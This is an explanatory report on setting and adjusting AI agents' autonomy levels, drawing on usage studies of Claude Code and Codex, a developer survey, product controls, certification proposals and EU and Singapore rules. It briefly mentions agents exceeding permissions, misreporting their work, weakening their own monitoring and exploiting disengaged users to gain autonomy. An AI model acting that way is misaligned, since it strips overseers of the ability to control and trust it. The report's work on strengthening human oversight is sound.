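Claude Code also stopped on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked about a vague request in 13%, so roughly half the stops resembled level-three consultations. Another 23% were requests for credentials or approval, which are typical of level four. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

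On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because the model sometimes reported a person where there was none but rarely missed one. Human involvement was 67% on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

The 0.8% is the share of actions that are irreversible, which makes the risk per job look smaller than it is. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions in a job takes 0.8 irreversible ones on average. Many agents only read and search, so others must take irreversible actions more often than that.

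Anthropic studied only its own models, between late 2025 and early 2026, and software work made up nearly half of the API calls. The company couldn't always tell real use from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, but these users may just be supervising less. A user who sees no approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so more auto-approval would lead to more interruptions even if users became no more attentive.

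A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approval explains only part of the rise. Assuming sessions have similar numbers of turns, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without it for the switch to explain the whole rise. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably changed in some other way too. They may have become more watchful or, as Anthropic notes, taken on harder tasks that need more input.

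People's reasons for interrupting give limited support to the idea of monitoring. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include dangerous actions, although some corrections may have prevented them.

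The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then. The figures may reflect differences between users rather than changes in each user's behavior over time.

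More interventions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides more direct evidence, which favours the less comfortable explanation. It asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities and how often they approved seven types of action without looking closely. Higher autonomy went with less careful approval in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type. The researchers also looked for signs that developers who gave more autonomy compensated with other safeguards, such as restricted access, and found none.

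Neither careful code review nor awareness of the risks was clearly linked to closer review of the agent's actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

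The survey relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and its sample wasn't representative. People who tend to choose high numbers on every scale would also account for some of the link between autonomy and careless approval. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether anyone became less careful over time.

Most of the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked it to (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

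Experience probably makes people better at steering an agent and less attentive to its individual actions. That may be acceptable if a sandbox or classifier guards against dangerous actions, but an employer shouldn't assume its most experienced users will catch them. A company could test this by repeating Anthropic's planted-command trial with new and experienced users working on their own projects.

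### Longer jobs and more agents

Later figures show users giving agents still more autonomy. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had ever switched off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share who had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The February trend can't simply be extrapolated past August, when an automated check replaced most prompts by default.

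In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people use Codex. For a small sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, they had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

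OpenAI's own staff used agents much more heavily than its customers did. In one week in June, about two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once, while 28.6% of users inside OpenAI had five or more at some point. The top 1% of its employees ran at least 71 hours of agent work on an average day, about as much as three agents working around the clock. Someone who spent eight hours a day just watching those agents would have to cover about nine hours of their work every hour.

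Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, since its staff know the models well and face no limits on use. The study measured how much work staff delegated but not how well they checked it. Still, nobody who runs that many agents can follow each one closely, whatever autonomy level its settings suggest.

### What products let users control

Users can lower an agent's autonomy only if the product gives them a way to do it. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) describes the controls in 30 widely used products at the end of 2025 and reports large differences between kinds of product.

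| Kind of product | Usual level | What the user can do during a task |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools (12) | One to three, higher in research modes | Often respond after each set of actions |
| Browser agents (5) | Four to five | Little: two offer no way to step in, though others ask before steps such as logins and payments |
| Business platforms (13) | One to two while a customer designs the agent, three to five once it runs | Often nothing: in six, an event such as a new email can start an agent that works with nobody involved |

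Feng defines an agent that works with nobody involved as level five, so the lower ratings for business platforms presumably apply to agents designed to ask a person a question or wait for approval. The design stage is therefore especially important, because it may be the last time a person decides anything about the agent's work.

Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that can act autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. Twelve products offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit.

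A control can exist without being described, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. A buyer can test for a stop control by starting a harmless job and trying to stop it halfway.

### Who can set or cap the level

Users usually set the level themselves. In the survey of coding-agent users, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The rest may reflect how each person varied autonomy between activities, or measurement error. This is worrying if the right level depends mainly on the task. Some of the variation is reasonable, because developers work on different systems. But for six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review.

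Settings based on the five levels may also confuse people. Wu and colleagues first asked about autonomy using Feng's user roles, but people who tried the draft survey found the options slow and hard to interpret. A setting that names a concrete action, such as "may send email", would probably be easier to understand than one labelled "consultant".

An agent could also adjust its own level. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that records the user's edits, corrections to plans, and approved or rejected commands, and uses them to decide how independently to work in later sessions. This spares the user from adjusting settings, and corrections are useful evidence of what the user wants. Approvals are much weaker evidence, because a tired user may approve commands without checking them, and the agent would then ask less often just when supervision is worst. Feng and colleagues warn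 that a misaligned agent might exploit a disengaged user to gain more autonomy. It would be safer to let the agent lower its own level but require a person to raise it.

Employers can override some individual choices. Claude Code lets administrators choose a default mode for the whole organisation, turn auto mode off, and list actions that the classifier must block even if a user asks for them. Employers can also use these controls to raise autonomy, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

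Feng and colleagues propose a cap from outside the company, an *autonomy certificate*. It would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a nonprofit organisation or a company could issue one in three steps:

1. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out the evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.
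2. The certifier runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the certifier issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If it fails, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, a tool that lets the agent edit a database creates new situations in which it should ask for approval. The developer would then have to apply again, although a minor change could go through a faster review.

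Certificates would be most useful when a company has to rely on an agent it didn't build. But a certificate that caps an agent's level across all its settings would have to state the highest one, so a product that ranges from level two to level four, like ChatGPT Agent, would be certified at level four even if most people use it at level two. The level is also a poor guide to risk. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level-four agent that can earn money after a user clicks once to approve is about as risky as a level-five agent that needs no click. And the test they suggest for assigning levels measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much it asks for.

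A company can do a simpler version of this itself. Liu and colleagues include the level of autonomy in their risk rubric. Levels one and two count as low risk, levels three and four count as medium, and level five always puts an agent in the highest tier. The recommended controls get stricter with each tier, from audit logs to an emergency off-switch to outside validation. This costs less than certification, but the company is judging its own agent.

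### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a level. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it works;
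- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to start. For high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, confirms that the original date was 2 August 2026 and that human oversight is among the postponed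 duties. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because an ordinary coding or research assistant usually isn't a high-risk system. Liu and colleagues also point out that the EU wrote the Act before agents were common. For a high-risk agent, a level-five design with only an off-switch would be hard to defend, since the supervisor couldn't override individual decisions. Levels two to four could all comply, but an approval button alone probably wouldn't be enough if the person pressing it didn't understand what they were approving.

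Singapore's guidance specifically for agents advises organisations on using them responsibly, according to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, and to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring to counter automation bias, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. In May the government published version 1.5, with feedback from more than 60 companies and new case studies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

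The checkpoints resemble level four, while Article 14 describes what supervisors must be able to do without specifying the arrangement. Anthropic argues in its February study that it is too early for rules to mandate particular arrangements, and that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from fewer approval prompts, but its argument is consistent with most of the evidence on approval. The argument doesn't count against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions, provided the approver has time to understand them.

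### When to raise the level

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends raising autonomy separately for each type of action, once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals without changing them. It also recommends always requiring approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread harm. Separating types of action is sensible because a good record of editing documents is no evidence that an agent can safely make payments.

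The 95% approval threshold comes from one practitioner's article and is not based on measurements. It is also too easy to pass, since Claude Code users already approve 97% of prompts. A company should count correct results instead of approvals.

A procedure for raising the level might look like this:

1. Choose one type of action whose mistakes people can notice and undo, and use software to limit what the agent can do.
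2. Have someone competent check a random sample of finished work without seeing who approved it. With the figures from the earlier cost example, ending level-three supervision would take 107 consecutive results without an error if an uncaught error loses 300 minutes, and 1,077 if it loses 3,000. (Both numbers give 95% confidence.)
3. Use the stop control, the undo function and the activity log on a test job to make sure they work.
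4. Raise the level for that type of action only, and record the date, the model, the tools and the person who made the decision.
5. Keep checking a smaller sample.

These steps are similar to what users want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its work.

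### When to lower it

Lowering an agent's autonomy level should require less evidence than raising it, because unnecessary supervision wastes minutes, while responding late to a real problem can do far more harm.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its permission or gives a false account of its work | Remove the access involved immediately, and restore it only when someone has found the cause |
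| Errors in the sample pass a limit set in advance | Return that type of action to its previous level |
| Supervisors miss planted errors | Stop relying on them for that action, and block it or add an automatic check |
| The only competent supervisor leaves | Pause consequential actions until someone can replace them |
| The agent starts reading material that outsiders can write | Require approval again for actions that could send data or money out |

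A single case of an agent weakening its own monitoring, as some of OpenAI's agents did, is enough reason to lower its autonomy level. The agent may have a good average record, but the company can no longer rely on that record.

The limit for ordinary errors has to allow for chance. Suppose a company accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 100 results a month. It will find two or more errors in about a quarter of months even if the rate is still 1%, so reacting to two would cause many false alarms. A limit of four would cause a false alarm in only about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the company would reach that limit in about three out of four months.

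Lowering the level should add a check without removing another, as a switch from a classifier to manual approval would.

### New models and new tools

A new model requires a new decision about the autonomy level because the existing track record comes from a different agent. The new agent may make fewer mistakes overall but in different situations, or it may be worse at asking for missing information. A new tool can change how much damage a mistake does even if the error rate stays the same, as when an agent that could only draft emails gains the ability to send them.

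Users don't seem to reconsider how much autonomy to allow when a new model comes out. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest Claude Code turns rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump at model releases. Anthropic suggests growing trust as one reason. The pattern looks more like habit than a series of decisions about particular models, although combined data from many users can hide sudden changes by individuals.

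Starting over after every update would be impractical because a company that needs 1,077 checked results may get a new model before it has collected them. Instead, it can save past tasks with known correct results, run the old and new models on them in a copy of its systems, and keep the current level if the new model does no worse on errors, questions and staying within limits. It should then check more results than usual for the first few weeks, since the saved tasks won't include every new kind of mistake. When the agent gets a new tool, only the actions that use it need to start again under approval.
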